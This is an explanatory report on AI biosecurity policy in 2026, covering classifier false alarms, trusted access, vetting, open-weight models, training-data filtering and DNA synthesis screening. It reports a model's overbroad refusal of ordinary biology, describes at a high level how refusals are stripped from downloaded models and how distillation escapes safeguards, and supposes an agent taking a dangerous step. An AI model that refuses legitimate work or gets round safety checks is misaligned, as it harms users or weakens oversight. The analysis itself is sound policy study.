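*Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (The News International, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 came out on June 9, users found that it would not answer even basic questions about biology. The filter also affected people who were not doing biology. In *‘There be Dragons’* (2026), a blogger describes asking Fable to use real predators as inspiration for the dragons in a fantasy world, which triggered the filter when Fable began searching for information about predators.

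Anthropic replied that it had known the launch settings would frustrate legitimate users, but that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. After the August update, people could more easily ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, but professional biology and drug development remained blocked.

False alarms can fall mainly on one group of users even when the overall rate is low. In the earlier example, a classifier wrongly flagged 10,000 of ten million requests, or 0.1%. Suppose that 50,000 of the requests came from working biologists, and that 8,000 of the false alarms were theirs. The classifier would then interrupt 16% of biologists' requests and only about 0.02% of everyone else's. A company could accurately report the 0.1% rate even if the tool was close to unusable for the biologists who complained.

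The published benchmarks have the same limitation. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. This small loss across science as a whole is little guide to the effect on virologists, whose ordinary work the safeguards may block almost entirely.

Fallbacks can also subtly affect the quality of research. A biologist who runs the same analysis on 200 samples may get some results from Fable and others from Opus, and differences between the models could then look like differences between the samples. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback for each request. The researcher can then see which model produced each result, but may still have to repeat the work with one model.

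Developers mainly accommodate professional scientists through trusted access programmes, which so far have opened slowly. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 first to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. The first participants joined the life sciences programme by September, and by November organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2. The launch settings therefore avoided a delay for most users by making biologists wait, often for five months or more. Members can also lose access. Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 for a time because of US export controls, then restored it to a set of US organisations once the government approved.

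Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for researchers for a year. A cheaper subscription does not by itself change what Fable's classifiers block. Small laboratories may benefit most from the lower price but also find it hardest to meet the security conditions for the less restricted models.

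## Why did developers call for more than alignment in 2026?

In 2026 the largest AI companies asked for protections that do not depend on how a model behaves, such as better defences against outbreaks, checks on people who order DNA, and vetting of scientists who use the strongest models. They did so mainly because capable models are spreading beyond the reach of any one company's filters, and because a company often can't tell from a technical request what the answer is for.

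The companies did not agree on a single programme. As of December 2026, they do not appear to have issued any joint statement calling for operational controls in place of alignment.

### From blocking to resilience

In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience of developers that AI security had "to move from one of blocking to one of resilience". *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026) reports his argument that companies cannot keep relying on restricted access and filters as powerful models spread. He wanted society as a whole to build defences instead of trusting AI companies to block everything they should. AI could contribute by helping researchers design countermeasures and detect threats.

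OpenAI's emphasis had been different in June 2025, when its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* described an approach "focused on prevention" and rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. But prevention already included more than alignment. Besides training its models to handle dual-use requests, the company was monitoring use, enforcing its rules and protecting its systems against theft.

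Prevention lowers the probability of an attack, while resilience lowers the damage it would do. The expected harm is the product of the two, so halving either one halves the total. A company's filters can lower the probability only of attacks that would have used its models. Faster vaccines and earlier warnings reduce the damage whichever model the attackers used, and they also help with natural outbreaks, but they often start to work only after people have fallen ill.

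OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published on 4 June, turned the idea of resilience into a plan with five parts:

- give vetted defenders access to advanced models
- speed up the development of vaccines and treatments
- build earlier warning systems
- improve diagnosis, preparedness and response
- measure the risks and benefits of AI in biology

The plan also includes cleaner indoor air and better respiratory protection, which would limit the spread of many diseases. OpenAI expects biological capabilities to keep spreading, so it wants trusted partners to build defences before less responsible people can use similar models to do harm.

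OpenAI's plan still includes blocking. It lists access controls, monitoring and investigation of abuse alongside model-safety research, and it bars approved users from dangerous research that would enhance a pathogen. The plan does not announce any shift of money or staff away from alignment research. It has no budget, deadlines or numerical targets, so it will be hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promises.

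### The letter to Congress

On the day OpenAI published its plan, Altman signed an open letter on synthetic DNA and RNA. Other signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Two think tanks, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress, organised the letter, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*.

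The letter's signatories asked Congress to make synthesis screening mandatory, as a bill introduced in February would do. Sellers would also have to keep records, and the rules would cover makers of synthesis machines. The signatories did not ask for tests, monitoring or identity checks from AI developers.

*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) had signatories as varied as executives of DNA companies, the Nobel laureate David Baker, and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of exaggerated claims about AI. They could agree because, as the text states, support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". The text also calls the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed". Scientists have known for more than two decades that people could misuse made-to-order DNA to rebuild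 viruses, and in 2009 DNA companies formed a group to develop voluntary safeguards.

Because people with such different views could sign it, the letter is weak evidence of what any of them thinks of alignment. Its argument about AI is that models may make it easier to get the knowledge needed for biological weapons, which makes the remaining barriers more important. In an invented example, a would-be attacker has a 1% chance of getting the necessary knowledge and an independent 20% chance of getting the materials, so the chance of getting both is 0.2%. A check that halves the chance of getting the materials cuts the overall chance by 0.1 percentage points. If AI raises the chance of getting the knowledge to 10%, the same check cuts the overall chance by a full percentage point, ten times as much.

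### Rules for the developers

Six days later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for rules that would apply to Anthropic itself. He described political institutions as wise but often too slow to prevent harm. Anthropic had previously pushed mainly for transparency laws, because the risks were not clear enough for precise regulation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Claude Mythos Preview's effect on cybersecurity convinced Amodei that frontier models posed real risks, and that serious biological risks might follow soon.

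Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic's policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The company also warned against giving regulators overly broad powers.

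Google DeepMind put more weight on AI as a defence. Its *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), published in July with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, describes more than 15 partnerships to prevent misuse, detect outbreaks and respond to them. One project would adapt the company's watermarking technology to biology, which could help DNA sellers recognise risky sequences designed by AI, but only if the design tool had added a watermark.

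That same week, Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI that industry would fund, technical experts would staff and the US government would oversee. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) also quotes Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, as saying that Google would not launch a model that reached a critical capability level without appropriate safeguards. King said none had reached that level, but Google DeepMind had put safeguards on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025, so it does not wait for proof that a model has reached the level before adding them.

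### September's calls for controlled access

In early September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were stepping up biological testing, access controls and other safeguards. OODA Loop's summary of the report, *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*, mentions no joint demand from the companies. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told the newspaper that much of the relevant knowledge is dual use.

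Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026), which summarises the same report, quotes an AI safety expert's warning of "a 'Mythos' moment" for biology, a reference to the sudden recognition that Anthropic's model could find weaknesses in most software. SecureBio expects biology to follow a similar path, but notes that a model can find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it without any physical work, whereas a person who wants to do biological harm still needs materials, equipment and laboratory work. The need for physical work makes dangerous biological abilities harder to recognise, but it also gives governments steps at which to intervene.

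On 10 September, Anthropic published its account of scientists whose purposes it could not establish, and concluded that trusted user programmes were "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". It wanted filters to remain on the most dangerous content and vetted users to have access to useful capabilities. A company would need information about the account and the institution behind it to tell whether a user is legitimate, and would have to keep enough data to identify misuse. Anthropic itself struggled to keep that data, and relaxed its retention rule the same month after businesses objected.

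### Where the positions differ

| Proposal | What it would require | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, January | Stronger defences across society | Society as a whole |
| Open letter, 4 June | Mandatory synthesis screening and records | DNA and RNA sellers, and makers of synthesis machines |
| OpenAI's plan, 4 June | Advanced models for vetted defenders, and better outbreak response | OpenAI, governments and research partners |
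| Amodei, 10 June | Mandatory outside testing | AI developers, evaluators and government |
| Hassabis, July | A standards body for frontier AI | AI industry and US government |
| Anthropic, September | Trusted access, filters and data retention | AI developers and their users |

Altman said that blocking would not scale, while Anthropic asked for more control over access. Both can be right, because a company can control who uses a model on its own computers even if it expects others to build similar models without such controls. OpenAI also vets users of its biology models, so the two companies seem to disagree mostly about how long these controls will remain useful.

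If unguarded models catch up with the best guarded ones after one year, but new defences take three years to build, access controls protect people for the first year and leave them exposed for the next two. If catching up takes four years, the controls protect people until the defences are ready. The choice between spending on access controls or resilience therefore depends on how long unguarded models take to catch up, but neither Altman's reported remarks nor OpenAI's plan includes an estimate.

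The proposals also differ in how binding they are. Altman and OpenAI described aims and voluntary partnerships, while Amodei and the letter's signatories asked for legal requirements. Anthropic's September conclusion is about what developers should do, and a rival could ignore it. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the US government to review new models instead of relying on voluntary consultations between companies and officials. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins told them the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

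### Can a model see what a request is for?

Anthropic argues for trusted access on the grounds that a user's intent is hard to see. A vaccine project and a weapons project may both need to know why a virus escapes the immune system. If they send identical requests, a model has no basis for answering one and refusing the other, however well its developer has trained it. Even a well-meaning model is as easy to deceive as a well-meaning laboratory assistant, so a company needs evidence beyond the request to tell the two projects apart.

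This argument about identical requests is sound, but it applies to classifiers as much as to alignment. A classifier works from the same words, which is why Anthropic said that one could not allow all the beneficial work and prevent all the harm. The important distinction is therefore between safeguards that examine a request and safeguards that examine the person making it. Several operational controls, including filters on requests and answers, belong to the first group, along with refusal training.

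Many dangerous requests, however, differ from legitimate ones. Anthropic gives the example of loading biological material into a device for spreading it. This is clearly dangerous, so a model can refuse to help without knowing anything about the user. A model can also refuse everyone who asks about a sensitive but legitimate subject, as Fable 5 did with almost all of biology at its launch. Developers can therefore block dangerous help even when users hide their intent, but honest scientists then lose help with legitimate work.

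A long conversation also contains more evidence than a single request. Anthropic says that exchanges which look beneficial can show clear warning signs when investigators read them in context. A model that remembers a whole project could ask what the work is for and detect when later requests don't fit the answer. Lying is harder over thousands of messages than in one, because the story has to stay consistent. Better-trained models could therefore detect some of what Anthropic wants to learn from account reviews, though a careful team could still keep a false story consistent.

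### How good does vetting have to be?

Vetting is worthwhile only if it is much more likely to admit a legitimate scientist than someone building a weapon. As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 users send the same request and one of them is working on a weapon. Each answer to a legitimate scientist does one unit of good, and answering the weapons project would do 200,000 units of harm on average. Answering everyone would then do about 100,000 units more harm than good, while refusing everyone would do neither harm nor good.

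Now suppose a vetting programme admits 60% of the scientists and has a 10% chance of admitting the weapons project. The scientists gain about 60,000 units and the expected harm is 20,000, for a net gain of about 40,000. If that chance is 30% instead, the net gain disappears.

More generally, let *g* be the share of legitimate scientists who pass and *b* the chance that a weapons project passes. Let *V* be the value of answering all the legitimate scientists and *H* the expected harm from answering the weapons project. Vetted access is better than refusing everyone when

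*g* × *V* > *b* × *H*

In the example, *H* is twice *V*, so scientists have to be more than twice as likely to pass as the weapons project. If the possible harm were 100 times as great, scientists would have to be more than 200 times as likely to pass. An ordinary application form is unlikely to distinguish between the two that well. This supports Anthropic's view that the most dangerous content needs filters as well as trusted access.

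Vetting should work best against a lone extremist with no laboratory or employer. It is much less reliable against a state programme that operates through a respectable institute. The institute's researchers might believe their work is defensive, as many at Biopreparat did, and fill in the application honestly. Vetters would have to investigate the institute itself, which would have strong reasons to hide the weapons programme.

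The scientists in Anthropic's cases worked in places the company does not serve. A strict identity check might have excluded them all, but only because of where they worked. The cases therefore show that location checks need to be harder to evade. They are much weaker evidence that a trusted access programme could recognise a weapons project in a country where Anthropic offers its models.

Biological work can be dangerous even when nobody intends harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. AI may increase both the amount of biological work and the number of people doing it, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that lack proper safety arrangements. Checking these people's motives would reveal no problem, so developers would also need to ask whether users have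 the training and facilities to do the work safely.

### What alignment still does

More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's plan. A company cannot check the employers and research plans of that many people, so for the general public it has to rely mainly on trained refusals and automated filters. Refusals suit blunt requests like those ChatGPT received in 2025. ChatGPT answered some of those requests accurately, which is a reason to improve refusals as well as to add other controls.

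Alignment also matters more when a model chooses its own actions, as agents do. A scientist might give an agent a broad, harmless goal, such as improving a vaccine candidate, and leave it to choose the steps. If one of those steps is dangerous, checking the scientist's identity and intentions would not prevent it, because the scientist never asked for it. The agent has to recognise the danger and stop, or a monitoring system has to catch the dangerous step.

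Some experts would prefer to avoid this problem by using systems built for particular research tasks. Bettelheim and Owens give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which does not plan and act on its own. One expert told them that autonomy creates uncertainty that could be quite dangerous. But specialised tools can also be used for harm, and a person can connect them to a general-purpose agent, so choosing a narrower system does not permanently remove the risk.

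Trusted access can increase the need for alignment. Vetted users face fewer filters, so protection depends more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. If someone steals a vetted user's account, for example, the identity check no longer helps, but a model that detects a sudden change in the work or refuses a plainly hostile request could still prevent harm.

### Who would vetting leave out?

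In its assessment of ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in 2025, NTI's *Risky Business* asked how OpenAI's trusted access programme would balance researchers' needs with security, what vetting process would ensure that qualified researchers got access, and how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop someone who abused it. OpenAI has since published application requirements, which partly answer the question about vetting. Its 2026 plan includes no target for how quickly the company should detect abuse.

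The plan's conditions for institutions, like those in the application terms, are easier for large organisations to meet. In the invented example above, 40% of legitimate scientists failed the vetting. If most of them worked in small laboratories or poorer countries, a programme that looked worthwhile overall would still widen the gap between these scientists and those at well-funded institutions.

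Excluding users could also make accidents more likely. The hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories that concern GovAI are among the users most likely to fail a check on facilities. If they turn to a less restricted model, they may do the same work with weaker safety advice and no oversight. Developers could offer them more limited access and help with laboratory safety, but somebody would have to pay for the extra supervision.

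Axios reports that Google's safety framework classifies giving models to trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as a "low-risk" restricted release. That is reasonable for a few partners whose work the company knows well, but less so as a programme grows, because the company knows less about each user and has more accounts to protect.

### Who gains from the proposals?

Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that the AI executives who signed the June letter were asking for protection against a threat their own technology had helped to create. DNA sellers and their customers would pay most of the direct costs of screening. Effective screening could reduce the pressure on AI developers to restrict their models, so the executives had a commercial reason to support it.

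Leaders of Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies and other DNA companies also signed. This weakens the charge that AI developers were simply passing the burden to another industry, but the DNA companies may have had their own interest in signing. Many large sellers already screen orders voluntarily, and a law would make their less careful competitors bear the same cost. It would also close an obvious gap in protection.

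Amodei faced the opposite suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Large developers can afford testing more easily than small ones. A trial like the $1.9 million one with beginners would be a minor expense for Anthropic but a serious one for a start-up. A law could reduce this advantage by covering only the most capable models or by publicly funding some of the tests.

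OpenAI and Google also have products to sell. Governments and research institutes that join OpenAI's biodefence programme will use GPT-Rosalind and later models, while Isomorphic Labs is developing a commercial drug-design business. Their defensive work may be valuable, but the companies benefit if public bodies depend on their systems. OpenAI says it will support independent evaluations, which could show whether its models help public bodies respond faster.

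Developers' motives cannot settle which rules are good if critics fault them both for seeking rules on others and for seeking rules on themselves. A more useful test is how much each argument depends on trusting the developers. The argument for checking DNA orders depends least on that trust, since scientists and governments made it long before the current AI companies existed. Anthropic's argument for trusted access depends on it more because it draws on private conversations that outsiders cannot examine, though anyone can follow the reasoning about hidden intent.

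What a company will sacrifice for safety is also informative. Anthropic frustrated paying customers when it blocked most biology on Fable 5. King's promise that Google would hold back a dangerous model could be much more expensive to keep, but King says Google has not yet had to keep it. Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. If governments set those triggers, a company with a profitable model ready for release would have less room to decide that the moment to act had not yet come.

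## Do the controls reach models anyone can download?

Identity checks, monitoring and bans work only while someone other than the user runs the model. Once a developer publishes the parameters, anyone can run a private copy without these controls. By December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed ones in general ability. A downloaded model still refuses dangerous requests by default, but users can remove those refusals. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to give more lasting protection, though researchers have shown this mainly with small models.

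### What a developer gives up

When someone runs a downloaded model, the developer has no account to close and no record of use to review. A company can fix a weakness in a hosted model's classifier for all customers at once, but it cannot change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which could filter requests and check identities. But a customer who objects to these checks can switch hosts or run the model at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the leading models within a year or less.

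Refusals are easier to remove from an open-weight model because users can alter the model itself, and refusal training leaves the hazardous knowledge in place. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in 2026. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, though it seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks. A good refusal score therefore applies to the model as released, and people may be using an altered version.

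### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first public closed model to reach an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the parameters, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

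Epoch AI has made similar estimates, and Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, has compared models on cybersecurity tasks.

| Ability | Open-weight models | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Average, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo, the leading US model, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
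| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, at release | 4 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

These estimates come from different tests, so they do not show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. They may also understate the gap, because developers may have had stronger unreleased models.

None of the estimates covers biology. The biology scores from 2026 suggest that open-weight models are further behind on difficult research questions than on troubleshooting. On World-Class Biology, the best open-weight model scored about 11 points below even GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested in April. SecureBio now has a public dashboard with scores for nine companies' models over more than three years, which could help estimate the gap in months.

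Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. With open-weight models three or four months behind, people could probably download one of similar general ability by the end of that year. This suggests that restricting a hosted model delays unrestricted access to its abilities by months rather than years. The delay may still be valuable if defenders use the time, and restrictions on the newest models still limit access to any abilities that open-weight models lack.

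### OpenAI's test of its own model

Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made a version that did not refuse requests and was as capable in biology as the researchers could make it. They had in mind an attacker with technical skill and a budget of millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

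This altered version scored one point above OpenAI's o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and below it on the company's other biology tests. On SecureBio's four tests it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in downloadable models. The results contributed to its decision to go ahead.

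The comparison with other open-weight models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it is, because OpenAI did not alter the others in the same way. But Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialist training data and used simple tools, so a determined group might get more out of the model. They also measured risk only by test scores, although a model that is cheaper to run or easier to adapt could be more dangerous at the same score.

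A larger problem with judging a release by what it adds is that small increases accumulate. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores two points higher than the best one already available. Each can fairly say that its release made little difference, but together they raise the score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk. They expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar rate.

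Few other developers have published comparable evidence, though Reflection AI has. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no uplift trial from Meta, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models. A developer that does no such tests may release a model without knowing what it can do, although outsiders can test it afterwards.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it processes huge amounts of text. If the developer removes hazardous text before this stage, the model may never learn what that text contains. Users can still train the finished model further, but they have to teach it the missing knowledge instead of just undoing its refusals.

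*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material on dual-use biology. The stricter filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a second version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored nearly half of them, which suggests that a word list alone discards a lot of harmless text.

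The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about weapons-related biology, and in one format they scored no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, and were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

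However, O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens of further training is not much in absolute terms, and that an attacker who could do that much could probably do more. They think good training data on dangerous subjects may be harder to get, but don't know how much of an obstacle this would be. Their models were also small, not competitive with others of the same size, and not trained as chatbots. The tests used multiple-choice questions about harmless facts, which are very different from the work of a weapons project.

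Filtered models can still use information that someone gives them, for example through a search engine. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no combination stopped every attack the researchers tried. They point out that a person with a search engine could look up the same information without the model. But a beginner may find the right paper and still need a model to explain it.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company had filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as expected from its general ability. Halving the text is much weaker than removing it, because a model may learn the same fact from the remaining copies. A larger model may also work out some of what it has not read. Wallace and colleagues add that restoring the filtered documents might have made their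 altered version more capable, but they did not test this.

### Better filters and what they cost

Later studies used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous biology. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing whole documents with hiding only the relevant tokens. A long article may contain one hazardous paragraph, and a filter that works on documents has to keep or discard the whole article. Hiding tokens removed as much medical knowledge as removing documents did, while preserving more of the neighbouring biology.

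In the study's largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token filtering needed more than 7,000 times as much computing as an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. With document filtering, it needed about 30 times as much. Both methods worked better as the models got bigger, which is promising, but leading models are far larger than any in the study.

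In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the text and also suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. In a one-billion-parameter model, restoring that knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also did some damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

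How much useful knowledge a model loses depends on what counts as useful. O'Brien and colleagues used school and college biology to test whether their models kept harmless knowledge, but left out virology because it overlapped too much with what they were trying to remove. Their results therefore suggest that a student or an engineer would lose little, but don't show whether the same is true for a vaccine researcher. In Rathi and Radford's study, the models trained with token filtering were about ten times less likely to answer ordinary health questions correctly. That was the aim of the experiment, but it would be a serious loss in a real product.

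The developer of a hosted model can avoid some of this loss. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the sensitive material and let only trusted users connect the model to a database of that material. An open-weight developer cannot do this because it cannot control what people connect to the copies they download.

Developers already filter for biology to some extent. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio supplied datasets and lists of dangerous topics that developers used in designing several leading models. It says this reduces dangerous abilities while preserving beneficial ones, but gives no figures and does not name the models.

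### Learning from a restricted model

A model trained on another model's outputs, a process called distillation, can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, because the classifiers and account checks stay on the original developer's computers. Refusals carry over only if the training data includes examples of them. Anthropic treated distillation as one of seven areas of harm in its September 2026 misuse report, alongside biological misuse and cyberattacks.

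A distilled model can learn only from the answers its developer could collect. By blocking most advanced biology on Fable, Anthropic also limits the biology a copy can learn directly from it. The copy can still pick up general skill at reasoning and using tools, which would be useful in biology too.

Distillation can also improve safety. Rathi and Radford describe earlier research in which a new model learned from one whose unwanted knowledge had been suppressed. The new model did as well as one trained only on harmless data. That research used very small models, but the method might let developers remove knowledge from an existing model more thoroughly than they can by adjusting it.

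### The case for open release

Open-weight models let scientists do work that closed ones refuse to help with. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models a question about a laboratory method used in clinical research. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Two Chinese open-weight models answered, and a specialist gave their best answers 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One question graded by one person is poor evidence about which model is best, but it shows that a biologist blocked by a filter can use an open-weight model instead.

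Cybersecurity defenders have had the same problem. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the AI platform Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in by an OpenAI model, after commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

Openness also allows independent scrutiny. CAISI and Reflection AI could test other developers' open-weight models without asking permission, whereas evaluators of a closed model often depend on its developer for access. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how filtering changes them. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of 16 notable open releases included the full training-data details that the usual definition of open source requires. Outsiders therefore cannot check directly how well those developers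 filtered out dangerous biology.

Other benefits have little to do with biology. Mozilla cites speech models for the Māori language and a model that diagnoses crop disease on a phone with no signal. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned in Hall's article whether a few companies should control the most powerful systems.

Supporters can also point to the small uplift that researchers have measured in the laboratory, an estimated 1.4-fold in the largest trial with beginners. Although its participants used closed models from mid-2025, the result is relevant to open-weight models because the participants worked without safety classifiers and people can now download models of at least similar general ability. But it is weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026, or about users with more training.

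Stoica also doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. The December figures support this. The best US open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would still have been the most capable download if the United States had banned open releases by its own companies. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

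This argument is weaker for a developer whose model would be the best available, because releasing it would give people something they could not otherwise get. The developer could offer the model only on its own computers for a few months before publishing the parameters. During that time it could watch for misuse, finish slower tests and still decide not to publish them, although people who need a private or offline copy would have to wait.

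## What can be controlled outside the model?

A person who gets advice from an unguarded model still has to obtain physical materials, and governments can regulate the sale of some of them. The most developed control of this kind is synthesis screening, in which sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA check orders and customers. As of December 2026, the US government is phasing in screening for research it funds, California has passed a screening law, and a bill covering the whole American market is still before Congress. Other proposals are meant to prevent laboratory accidents and contain outbreaks faster.

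### Checks at the point of sale

When an order arrives, the seller's software compares it with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous organisms or toxins. The seller also verifies the customer, for example by checking their institution, publications and any sanctions against them. If something looks wrong, the seller can ask what the order is for, refuse it or report it. The seller keeps a record that investigators can later use to trace who bought what.

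Screening works best when DNA sellers check both the order and the customer. Many people who order a sequence of concern are developing vaccines or diagnostic tests, so a match alone is weak evidence of bad intent. A customer's university job is also weak evidence of good intent if the seller doesn't know what the customer is buying. An AI developer sees only what a user types, whereas a DNA seller knows which physical product will go to which customer.

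Screening also works whichever model a person used, because the seller sees the same order whether the buyer got advice from Claude, a downloaded model with its refusals removed, or a textbook. Screening is therefore one of the few safeguards that a new open-weight release does not directly weaken, although better models may help more people get as far as placing an order.

The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes a comparison of synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, including ordinary laboratory equipment. Synthetic DNA was judged the best place to intervene because most ways of engineering a dangerous pathogen depend on it, an order reveals more about its purpose than the purchase of a pipette does, and fairly few companies can make long, accurate sequences. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects,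 wrote the guide, so they are not neutral. But the argument about pipettes is hard to dispute, since every biology laboratory buys them.

American companies developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), but voluntary coverage is still incomplete.

Screening can also deter people from placing an order. IFP compares it with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped American police recover stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars were equipped. The comparison only partly holds, because a professional thief steals many cars and fears prison, while someone planning a mass killing may need only one order and may not expect to survive.

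IFP also worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, to model how an attacker might respond to screening. They found that patchy screening does very little and that protection improves quickly once most sellers take part. This is a strong argument for requiring screening by law rather than waiting for more sellers to volunteer. However, the model relies on assumed probabilities, because there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

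### Federal policy since May 2025

The US government's 2024 framework required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened, and the companies vouched for their own compliance. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, President Trump issued an executive order in May 2025 directing agencies to revise or replace the framework. The order also called for enforcement and for a strategy to extend screening to research without federal funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

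The replacement U.S. DNA screening policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, lists what a supplier must do to qualify: send orders through a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The previous minimum was three years, according to a summary by Rutgers University. Keeping records longer helps if investigators discover a project years after its first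 purchase.

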